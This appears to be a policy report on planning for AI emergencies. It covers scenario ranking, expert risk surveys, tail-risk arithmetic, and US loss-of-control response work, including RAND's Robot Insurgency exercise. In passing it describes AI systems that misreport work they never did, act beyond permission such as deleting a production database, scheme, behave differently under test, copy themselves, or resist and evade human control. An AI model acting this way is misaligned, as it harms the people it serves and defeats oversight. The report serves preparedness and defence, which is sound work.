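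At the other extreme, raters judged none of the listed capabilities indispensable in a scenario about winning the race to artificial general intelligence. The researchers suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem isn't an emergency that responders can deal with. A planning method should allow for the second conclusion, because some dangers need a change of policy rather than an emergency plan.

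Because coordination did so well, the paper recommends two steps that need few resources. Governments should name a lead institution for each class of emergency, and check which contacts they already have with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Mengesha's earlier paper goes further and proposes a public registry of scenarios, where AI developers, cloud companies and agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had committed. A cloud company might then discover that three agencies expected to give it orders, or that none did. But companies have little reason to reveal such plans or be bound by them, so Mengesha suggests rewards, such as access to public computing power, and financial bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act.

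### Can planners do without likelihoods?

The August paper claims that a government could act before agreeing on how likely the emergencies are, or even on how much risk it will accept. It says this would be possible only if the ranking stays much the same under different rules once more experts have rated more capabilities.

Agreement between the rankings would be weaker support than it sounds, because the rules overlap and some agreement is built in. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule in that scenario, and any that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. The decisive-only rule, which requires the most effectiveness, produced a different order.

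The choice of scenarios also brings back assumptions about likelihood. In a library of 32 scenarios, a capability that is useful in all eight loss-of-control scenarios and no others scores 25%. If someone adds eight more loss-of-control scenarios where it is also useful, its score rises to 40%, although the actual risk has not changed. Counting every scenario equally ranks capabilities as if all scenarios were equally likely. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the make-up of the library becomes "the implicit weighting", and that explicit weights would bring back the need to predict.

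Their library also leans towards severe scenarios, because the researchers chose the more severe ones when several fitted the same combination of answers. They then compared the library with the British government's five possible worlds for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those worlds, but most could not happen in the one called "Slow Burn". An official who expected that world could reasonably reject much of the list, and the argument would again be about likelihood.

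The worst-case rule also rests on a contested judgement about severity. Shutting down the escaped model passes or fails depending on whether the raters think the escape is an existential threat or only a global catastrophe. The pilot classed only seven scenarios as existential, and found just four capabilities, all forms of containment, that those scenarios required and global catastrophes did not. A government preparing for the worst would find such a short list useful, but the pilot had not yet scored the severity of the cyber scenarios, and a few changed scores elsewhere could alter the list.

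The claim is strongest for cheap measures. Suppose an AI emergency would cost $100 billion and a measure would halve the damage. The measure is worth $5 billion to someone who puts the chance of the emergency at 10%, and $50 million to someone who puts it at 0.1%. Both should agree to spend $1 million on deciding who is in charge. They will not agree on a $500 million system for monitoring data centres, and no decision rule in the paper can settle that disagreement. The researchers say their method cannot allocate money between classes of emergency or determine when a government should invest.

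Even so, the method improves on planning for a single worst credible scenario. If British officials had filled a table with both "spreads slowly enough to trace" and "spreads too fast to trace", they would have found it hard to write a plan for only one of them. The method requires planners to state which kinds of emergency they have considered, so outsiders can point out any that are missing.

### A team that is ready for anything

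One way to prepare for emergencies that are not in any scenario library is to have capable people on call. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people, including scientists, lawyers, managers and policy specialists. Each would need at least a 90% chance of being able to drop other work at two days' notice. A "dormant" organisation would already have legal registration, money and managers, and someone would watch for events that should activate it. The reservists would practise together for one or two weeks every year.

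The idea came from a group of researchers who had advised governments during COVID-19. They most often lacked project managers, and thought they would have done much better if they had trained together first. This fits Quarantelli's view that planning is more than the written plan. But it is only one group's account of its own work, and the proposal was for a private team with no power to give orders.

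Such a team is also difficult to fund between emergencies. Full-time members would spend most of their time waiting, so the proposal relied on reservists. When Sempere later took up the project in *ALERT*, the plan was to avoid building a formal institution at first. The work has continued under the name Sentinel.

A team that can find out what is happening would probably pass the August paper's no-regret test in most scenarios and its decisive-only test in very few. Diagnosis could be especially valuable with AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* says the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. It also warns that such an emergency could spread through connected networks in minutes. Reservists with two days' notice would then arrive far too late to contain it.

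A government could therefore use reservists alongside prepared orders like FEMA's 250 mission assignments. In the case of the escaped model, the order to shut down the servers and the authority to issue it have to exist before Monday. The reservists could start on Thursday and help work out why some copies were still running.

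## Asking experts for the worst credible AI scenario

Mengesha and colleagues tried to rank response capabilities without first asking how likely each AI emergency was. Other researchers have asked experts that question. An Australian survey and a larger international one produced figures a government could use to set an upper limit. A Canadian exercise looked at extreme scenarios without giving them probabilities.

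### Five threats to Australia

In August 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that lobbies for AI regulation, published a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. According to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs. Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, and the researchers, led by Greg Sadler, applied the British method to AI.

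They asked about five threats. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, defines each threat and gives examples. An unreliable AI agent attempts the right task badly, for example by reporting security tests it never ran. An unauthorised agent does something nobody asked for, such as breaking into a confidential database to complete market research. "Open-weight misuse" means someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. "Access to dangerous capabilities" means a model gives people skills that used to take years to learn, such as advanced hacking or making biological weapons. The fifth threat is loss of control, for example when an AI built to improve itself rewrites its own code in ways that people can no longer understand.

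These definitions describe how the harm would start, and the experts estimated its size. Each expert judged how likely a threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses) in Australia within five years. They separately judged how severe the harm would be if it happened. The top rating, "catastrophic", began at 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses.

| Threat | Experts who thought at least moderate harm was likely (55% or more) | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses if it happened |
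|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% |
| Unauthorised agents | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

The experts considered loss of control both the least likely threat and the most dangerous. More than half (54%) expected it to be catastrophic if it happened, and 93% thought the government's existing measures against it were inadequate. As a group, they put its likelihood at 10% to 20%, according to The Strategist. They put the likelihood of access to dangerous capabilities, their top priority, at 40% to 50%, and expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths a year in Australia if it happened.

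Sadler's team used the British register as a benchmark and concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The comparison of likelihoods is a little unfair because British officials estimate the chance of the worst-case scenario itself, whereas the Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm from about nine deaths upwards. If that chance is 15% and half of such incidents would be catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe is 7.5%. British officials give their pandemic scenario a 5% to 25% chance, so the conclusion about likelihood may still hold.

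The comparison of consequences is weaker. An AI incident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands would both get the top Australian rating, but a planner who needs to know how many hospital beds to prepare can't treat the two as similar.

Counting deaths per year is also a problem because it doesn't distinguish a single disaster from steady losses. Road accidents kill about 1,300 Australians a year, and the country deals with them through speed limits and safer cars rather than an emergency plan. Mistakes by unreliable AI agents could cause harm in the same scattered way.

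### 272 experts and 24 risks

The larger survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's reasoning between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own ratings. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

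For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Someone who put 20 points on the top level was giving catastrophe a 20% chance. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Two of them are deaths and financial losses:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | none | up to $10,000 |
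| Minor | none | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks.

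The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Both of those figures then fell to 12%. The figure for "competitive dynamics", in which developers race each other and release unsafe systems, fell from about 17% to 7%. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and all of them stayed above 5%.

It's hard to know what policies those reductions represent because the researchers deliberately kept the description short. One expert may have imagined safety tests and another a treaty. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work. The results suggest that the panel thought precautions were worth taking, but they don't show how much a better emergency plan would contribute.

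The scale causes more trouble for planners because its top level has a minimum but no maximum, which puts a $100 billion loss in the same category as human extinction. A government that accepted the 21.5% figure would know that something very bad was fairly likely, but not whether to prepare for a million deaths or a hundred million.

A harm can also reach the top level without any emergency. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion over five years, although AI is responsible for only part of them. Environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment" were among the five risks that stayed above 10%, and British officials would probably call both chronic.

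Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% figure as a reference level for comparing risks. They say the estimates summarise what experts believe, not how often such events happen. The 18 figures can't be added together, because one catastrophe could involve several risks.

A different survey shows how much the wording matters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, researchers asked AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in May and June 2026 how likely it was that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. If it did happen, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

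That is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5%, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million and the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks. Some of the gap arises because the Delphi scale also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, and because its figures are averages rather than medians. But the two groups of experts probably also disagree.

The same forecasters estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030. The median expert put it at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. A government that considered anything below 0.5% not credible would plan for this catastrophe only if it expected rapid progress, so its upper limit would depend on a forecast about AI research.

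### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry spent a day in Ottawa discussing what AI could mean for national security by 2030. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office ran the exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains how the organisers built the scenarios.

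They started from three uncertainties: how fast AI would improve, whether people could control it, and how many companies or countries would lead the field. With five possible answers to the first question, two to the second and three to the third, there were 30 combinations. The organisers chose five scenarios:

- AI stops improving, but people adopt it widely and criminals misuse it.
- AI does much of the work that people do at computers and may be one breakthrough away from matching humans at everything.
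- Rival companies or countries each control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks.
- One company or country controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control a superintelligence.

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments had neglected them. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers were counting on it.

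Asking experts for the worst credible scenario is a good way to find out what a government has failed to consider. It can't show how many of the scenarios deserve a budget, because the organisers set likelihood aside and considered what would follow if each one happened. Cass-Beggs and da Mota still use probability to argue for planning, writing that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to have plans. Someone who put the chance at 0.01% might not agree.

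### What several rounds of questions can correct

In structured elicitation, such as a Delphi survey, experts first write down their estimates privately, because people in a meeting tend to drift towards the view of the most senior or confident person. They then give their reasons, discuss them in person or in writing, and revise their estimates.

Experts' reasons for their estimates are often more useful than the estimates themselves. Suppose one engineer tells the hospital director from the earlier example that a power cut could last four days, and another says ten. The second engineer may know that replacement transformers have to come from abroad, in which case the first should probably raise their estimate. Or the second may have been thinking of a different region, so the two don't actually disagree.

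*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining this procedure with calibration, which means checking whether an expert's probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. The Delphi researchers chose specialists without a record of good calibration because they thought general forecasters would not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

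More rounds of polling don't help when all the experts overlook the same possibility. Before 2011, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible. Three rounds of anonymous polling would probably have made them more confident in a magnitude limit that was too low.

The procedure also cannot correct for who agreed to take part. For the Delphi survey, the researchers tracked 826 direct invitations and nominations by colleagues, and 163 of these (about 20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, which left just 34 people for one risk. Nearly four in five of the experts were from Europe or North America.

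The Australian and Delphi surveys also share contributors, so they don't count as two independent confirmations. Sadler co-authored the Delphi study, and its lead author, Alexander Saeri, contributed to the Australian one.

The Delphi experts still disagreed widely after the final round, most sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Averaging their estimates would hide this disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10%, which none of them believes. A planner who sees all ten answers can at least ask the tenth expert to explain the higher estimate.

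A badly framed question can also end up in a survey. The researchers asked about harm to AI systems, but their scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. Experts interpreted the question in different ways, and the researchers left the answers out of their main charts.

### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on difficult school mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of them by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

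Some predictions have instead overestimated the effects of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI methods, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

Neither record is much evidence of how accurate forecasts of catastrophe are, and nobody can score those forecasts until the five-year periods end in 2030. Even then, one outcome will barely test a 10% forecast, because a good forecaster would expect the event not to happen nine times out of ten. The record is still a reason to be wary of any limit that depends on what AI can't do yet. If experts exclude a scenario because no model could run a cyber attack without human help, for example, the scenario may become credible before the plan is finished.

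### How far an emergency could exceed the limit

Planners can't tell from a worst credible scenario how bad an emergency is likely to be if it exceeds the limit, because that depends on how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows.

For people's heights, the probability of more extreme values falls very fast. Someone taller than 2 metres is usually only slightly taller, so a doorway built for a 2-metre person would be only a few centimetres too low for most people who don't fit. Deaths in wars are different, because the largest wars have killed many times more people than other large wars. Statisticians call this a "heavy tail", and Touzet and colleagues expect AI risks to have one too.

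The power law is a common model of a heavy tail. If an event exceeds the planning limit *u*, the chance that it also exceeds some larger harm *x* is (*u*/*x*)^*a*. The exponent *a* sets how quickly the probability falls. Events more than ten times the limit make up 1% of those that exceed it when *a* is 2, and about 8% when *a* is 1.1.

As long as *a* is greater than 1, the average harm from events that exceed the limit is:

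*a* · *u* / (*a* − 1)

Every such event causes at least *u*. Integrating (*u*/*x*)^*a* over every *x* above *u* gives the average excess, *u*/(*a* − 1). Adding *u* to this gives the formula.

The example below uses a limit of 1 million deaths, where the Delphi survey's top category begins. Its exponents are illustrative, because nobody has enough data on AI incidents to measure one.

| Exponent | Average deaths once the limit is exceeded | Half of these events stay below |
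|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 1.4 million |
| 1.1 | 11 million | 1.9 million |

When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Capping deaths at 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive, makes the average finite but heavily dependent on the cap. With *a* at 0.5, the capped average is about 180 million. Even when *a* is 1.1, the cap lowers the average from 11 million to about 7 million.

The typical event over the limit is therefore fairly close to it, while a few enormous ones account for much of the expected harm. Raising the limit helps less than it might seem to, because when *a* is 1.1, doubling the limit roughly halves the chance of exceeding it but also doubles the average excess when that happens. It may be cheaper to plan what people will do once the limit is passed. The hospital, for example, could have decided which wards to close first.

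Experts can show how heavy they think the tail is by giving probabilities for two levels of harm. Suppose a panel estimates a 10% chance of more than 1 million deaths and a 1% chance of more than 10 million. A tenfold increase in harm makes the event ten times less likely, so the tail exponent is 1. If the second estimate were 0.1%, the exponent would be 2. The Delphi survey couldn't produce this estimate for harm above a million deaths because its scale has no higher level.

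### Who should choose the limit

AI companies know the most about their unreleased models, so a panel without access to their evidence would rely on old information. But a company may want a low limit, because a high one could mean expensive precautions or a delayed launch. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the losses directly, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Oil companies had a similar conflict of interest when they calculated their own worst-case spills, and BP's regulator approved a figure that BP did not explain in its plan.

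A company can also gain from exaggeration. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that AI companies may have reasons to overstate their progress, and a frightening scenario can make a product look impressive. A government therefore can't correct for this conflict of interest by adding a fixed margin to the companies' estimates.

Outside groups have interests as well. Good Ancestors used its survey to argue for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute. The institute was about to open by January 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The group's advocacy doesn't make the experts' estimates wrong, but a government that wants to set a limit should choose its own panel.

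Touzet and colleagues suggest one way to divide the work of assessing AI risks. Developers would model how their systems could cause harm, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk that policymakers had set in advance.

Governments could set a planning limit in much the same way. Companies would have to hand over test results and records of incidents. Experts with no financial stake would estimate how likely harms of several sizes are and publish their disagreements. Ministers would then choose the limit and publish their reasons, so that others could challenge a limit set low to save money.

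Cloud companies should take part as well, because a government could not shut down an escaped model without their help. The Delphi experts gave the providers of computing power and data relatively little responsibility for addressing AI risks, which may be fair for prevention but not for emergency response. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* proposes including data centre operators in the response alongside AI companies and experts.

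### How often to revise it

In 2023, British officials wrote a set of AI scenarios for 2030, which they published in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* explains that they have since produced a new set, partly because AI had advanced dramatically. The Delphi researchers finished collecting answers in November 2025 and published them in June 2026.

Even a fast survey can soon be out of date. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the first release of an AI model by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because the company had already released the models, but a forecaster would have wanted to know about it.

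A panel could meet every year and whenever a trigger occurs. One trigger might be a test in which a model copies itself to rented servers without human help. Another might be an incident that causes half as much harm as the current limit. These triggers would give experts a specific reason to reconsider, without requiring them to watch every new model.

Frequent changes also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may be stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is less severe for preparations that are easy to change. Officials can redraft a shutdown order in a week if the limit rises, but they should seek stronger evidence before building a reserve power supply for the whole country.

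### Whether to leave out extinction

Human extinction is the hardest case when setting a limit on what to plan for. There is a practical argument for leaving it out, since no hospital or food reserve could help afterwards. If planners used it as their baseline, every other emergency would look small by comparison, and a finance ministry might stop taking the plan seriously.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota agree that it would probably be too late to stop an uncontrolled superintelligence once it could outthink humanity, but they recommend an internationally coordinated plan for catching one earlier. Responders would isolate or destroy the data centre running it. If it had already escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and every computer it could have infected, so countries would need paper records and other ways to function without digital systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota regard this as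 a last resort and would much rather prevent such a system from being built, partly because it might hide or persuade people not to act.

Since planners can prepare for that earlier stage, the dispute is about whether they should count all the deaths from extinction when deciding how drastic a response can be. Suppose that shutting down the internet would kill 10,000 people, and officials see a 1% chance that an escaped system would otherwise kill everyone. If they count at most 100,000 deaths, the shutdown saves an expected 1,000 lives and isn't worth it. Counting all 8 billion people raises the expected number saved to 80 million, far more than the shutdown would kill.

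Counting everyone creates a different problem, because the same arithmetic would justify the shutdown even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 800,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small during an emergency, so almost any alarming report could seem to justify switching off the internet. Shutdowns over false alarms would kill people, and officials might ignore the next warning.

A reasonable compromise is to leave extinction out when deciding how many beds or generators to buy, but include it when deciding which emergency powers to prepare. Officials would also need to agree beforehand what evidence each step requires. Finding a copy of the model outside its developer's computers might justify isolating one data centre, since officials could have it reconnected the same day if they were wrong. A national shutdown should require much stronger evidence, such as proof that the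 copies are spreading faster than anyone can remove them.

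## Government response plans for AI emergencies in the United States and China

A rule about how much evidence justifies a shutdown is of little use unless an official has the power to order one. By December 2026, American researchers had proposed several ways to organise the response to a loss of control over AI and rehearsed one such emergency with current and former officials. The US government had publicly adopted only a small part of what they wanted. China had put AI into its national emergency plan and issued a response guide for companies, but its rules mostly covered harms much less severe than a catastrophe.

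### Deciding that an emergency has begun

Governments often have to deal with crises they hadn't planned to focus on. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad before the attacks of September 2001, and that the Arab uprisings pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it. An AI emergency could take over a president's agenda in the same way, but only after someone recognised it.

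RAND, an American research organisation, published two reports in 2025 on responding to a loss of control. In one, Somani and colleagues found problems with detecting an incident, escalating it (getting the right people to treat it as an emergency) and containing it.

Detection depends mostly on the developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent testers check only some of this work. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and once people can download a model and alter it, it may go unmonitored. Experts also do not agree on which warning signs matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) and the manipulation of vulnerable people.

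Nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. If a model tried to copy itself to another server, one company might treat this as a bug to fix, while another might call the government. Somani and colleagues want developers to write down when they would escalate and to practise doing it. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect employees who raise the alarm.

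They expect containment to require ordinary cyber defences, but these may be too weak, especially if an AI system has gained control of a lot of resources before anyone notices. They advise developers to prepare fast, flexible measures.

Their definition of loss of control includes "potentially catastrophic consequences" but sets no upper limit. The recommendations are also fairly general, listing work for governments and developers to do before either could carry out a plan.

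In RAND's other report, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this planning is urgent and outline how to start it. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the outline concentrates on the institutions and governance a response would need. That seems a sensible place to start, because a threshold can't be set until someone is responsible for setting it.

### Three degrees of loss of control

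Part of the difficulty is that people use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of an AI coding tool that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This arguably counts under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't count under the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. A government that used the first definition to trigger its emergency response would be declaring emergencies all the time, while one that used the second might not declare an emergency until it was too late to do much.

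Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees instead:

- A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A *strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

They arrived at these by reading 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, and kept those that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyber attack, economic disruption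 and the manipulation of people.

The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion. It comes from an American risk assessment of 2011, in which a cyber attack on data counted as a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses. (The researchers adjusted the figure for inflation. For earthquakes and floods the same assessment used only $100 million.)

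The 12 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, all well above the threshold, which suggests that researchers rarely write about small failures. A more serious problem for planners is that the middle category runs from $1.4 billion to almost $550 trillion, a nearly 400,000-fold range. Officials therefore can't use the categories to decide how many engineers or generators to have ready.

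The categories are supposed to reflect both how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, because few of the scenarios discussed how long the harm would last. Their chart therefore can't distinguish a blackout that costs $50 billion in a week from a fraud that costs $50 billion over five years, although the two would need very different responses. About half of the estimates came from existing research, and the rest were rough calculations. The researchers acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure and invite others to improve on it.

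The upper end of this scale is extinction. To prevent incidents, Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask, before using an AI system, how sensitive the setting is, what the system could reach and what it has permission to do. An AI that drafts maintenance schedules for a power station, for example, doesn't need to be able to change the station's settings. They also call for emergency response plans that are broad and easy to put into effect. They expect such plans to stay necessary even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals, since a system with good goals can still malfunction.

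### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's framework, which the Transformative Futures Institute published in May 2026, covers the response in more detail. It starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher writes response plans only for cases where control can be regained. For the rest, the only useful work is to make them less likely.

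The upper limit is the point at which people could no longer recover, regardless of how many died. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents below that limit into three classes by how much infrastructure it would be worth restricting to stop them.

| Class | What responders might restrict |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility, such as one data centre |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, or autonomous robots |
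| 2 | Critical infrastructure across a wide area, including electricity |

A class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently, and would require very strong evidence and approval from the most senior political leaders. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so responders might have to go straight from a local measure to a national one.

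The response also depends on how people lost control. In an accidental case, many AI systems might react to each other faster than anyone could follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for this, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too far, which cut the connection quickly and are easy to reset. In an adversarial case, where an AI system deliberately resists human control, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had checked that the threat was gone. If they lifted the restrictions before removing the system, they could face the same emergency again.

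This distinction is useful as long as someone can tell the two cases apart during an emergency. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to do that. It also doesn't cover how to detect an incident or how governments would work together, though a large incident would almost certainly cross borders.

Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of containment once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would. Suppose that shutting down a region's networks would cost $5 billion, and that an incident does $1 million of damage on Monday, then ten times as much each day as the day before. Officials who wait for the damage to pass $5 billion will act on Friday, after losing about $11 billion. It would make more sense to compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it is likely to prevent. Officials could then act on Tuesday or Wednesday, though with less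 certainty that the damage would keep growing.

The paper's most useful idea is to make the shutdown itself less harmful. If hospitals had backup power and cities had enough food to last through it, the same shutdown might cost $2.5 billion. It would then be worth ordering sooner and on weaker evidence, and leaders would be less afraid to order it. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher finds that no state has acted on this research.

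Preparations of this kind can also raise the upper limit. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is to give large power stations a manual off switch that no cyber attack could override. If that works, some emergencies that would have been beyond recovery become recoverable, though very expensive. The hospital that learned to run on half its fuel extended its limit in a similar way. Most of these measures would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyber attack, so a government needn't agree with Gruetzemacher about AI to pay for some of them.

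The paper also suggests that strong preparations could deter an AI system from trying to seize control. This is much more speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances of success and act cautiously.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise on responding to an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs over two months, each with different players. The players took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers and had two hours to work through a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

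In the first half, a huge cyber attack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second half takes place a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls and whose motives are unknown. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories.

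Of the 50 players, 7 were current or former senior government leaders, 10 were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 players in the third.

In the first half, the players couldn't agree on who was responsible, and their answers led to policies the United States could hardly pursue at the same time. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

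They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have reached. They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which machines those were, whether the government could shut them down, or what would happen to the people who relied on them. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

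In two of the runs, players discussed what to ask of the public, but neither group settled the question. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players also had no idea what the AI agents' goals were or how to communicate with them, and in one run they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that any response would use.

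Afterwards, players most wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, infrastructure with secure backups, and a detailed response plan. They wanted to be able to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and thought the United States had neither done the thinking needed for such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

Much of the information they lacked could have been collected earlier, such as which companies operate the machines and what stops working when the machines are off. Such details belong in a plan. No one could have known in advance whether China was responsible, but a plan could specify which agency investigates and what to do in the meantime. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, by Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, describes how to produce such a plan. Planners survey the threats, agree on objectives, work out possible courses of action, draft the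 plan and then look for what could go wrong with it. They then rehearse it and keep it up to date.

### What two hours of play can show

An exercise like this is good at exposing unanswered questions. When experienced people try to order a shutdown in an invented emergency and don't know whom to call, they have found a real gap. The exercise can also show where they disagree, as they did over China.

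The RAND exercise, like the Canadian one in Ottawa, can't show how likely the emergency is or how large an emergency to plan for. RAND's designers decided that the agents would spread around the world in a week, and they focused on loss of control because people often describe the possible harm as very large. Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. They reached that conclusion partly because of how far the designers had let it spread before the second half began.

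The players' wish for a detailed plan is also weaker evidence than it seems. They had two hours and had done no preparation, so they would naturally have liked someone to have done the work for them. They also didn't have to fund the plan or choose between it and the other things they asked for. To find out whether a detailed plan helps, RAND could give one to half of the groups and compare the results, as the researchers did with surgical checklists. Smith and colleagues may do something similar in later runs, by giving players ready-made plans to criticise or letting them find out quickly who launched the attack.

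CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues that uncertainty about such scenarios calls for a nimble approach, with well-informed policymakers and a speedy response. A detailed plan can fit this approach, because an official who already has a drafted order, like FEMA's mission assignments, can act quickly and still decide not to send it.

### China's national plan and its guide for AI companies

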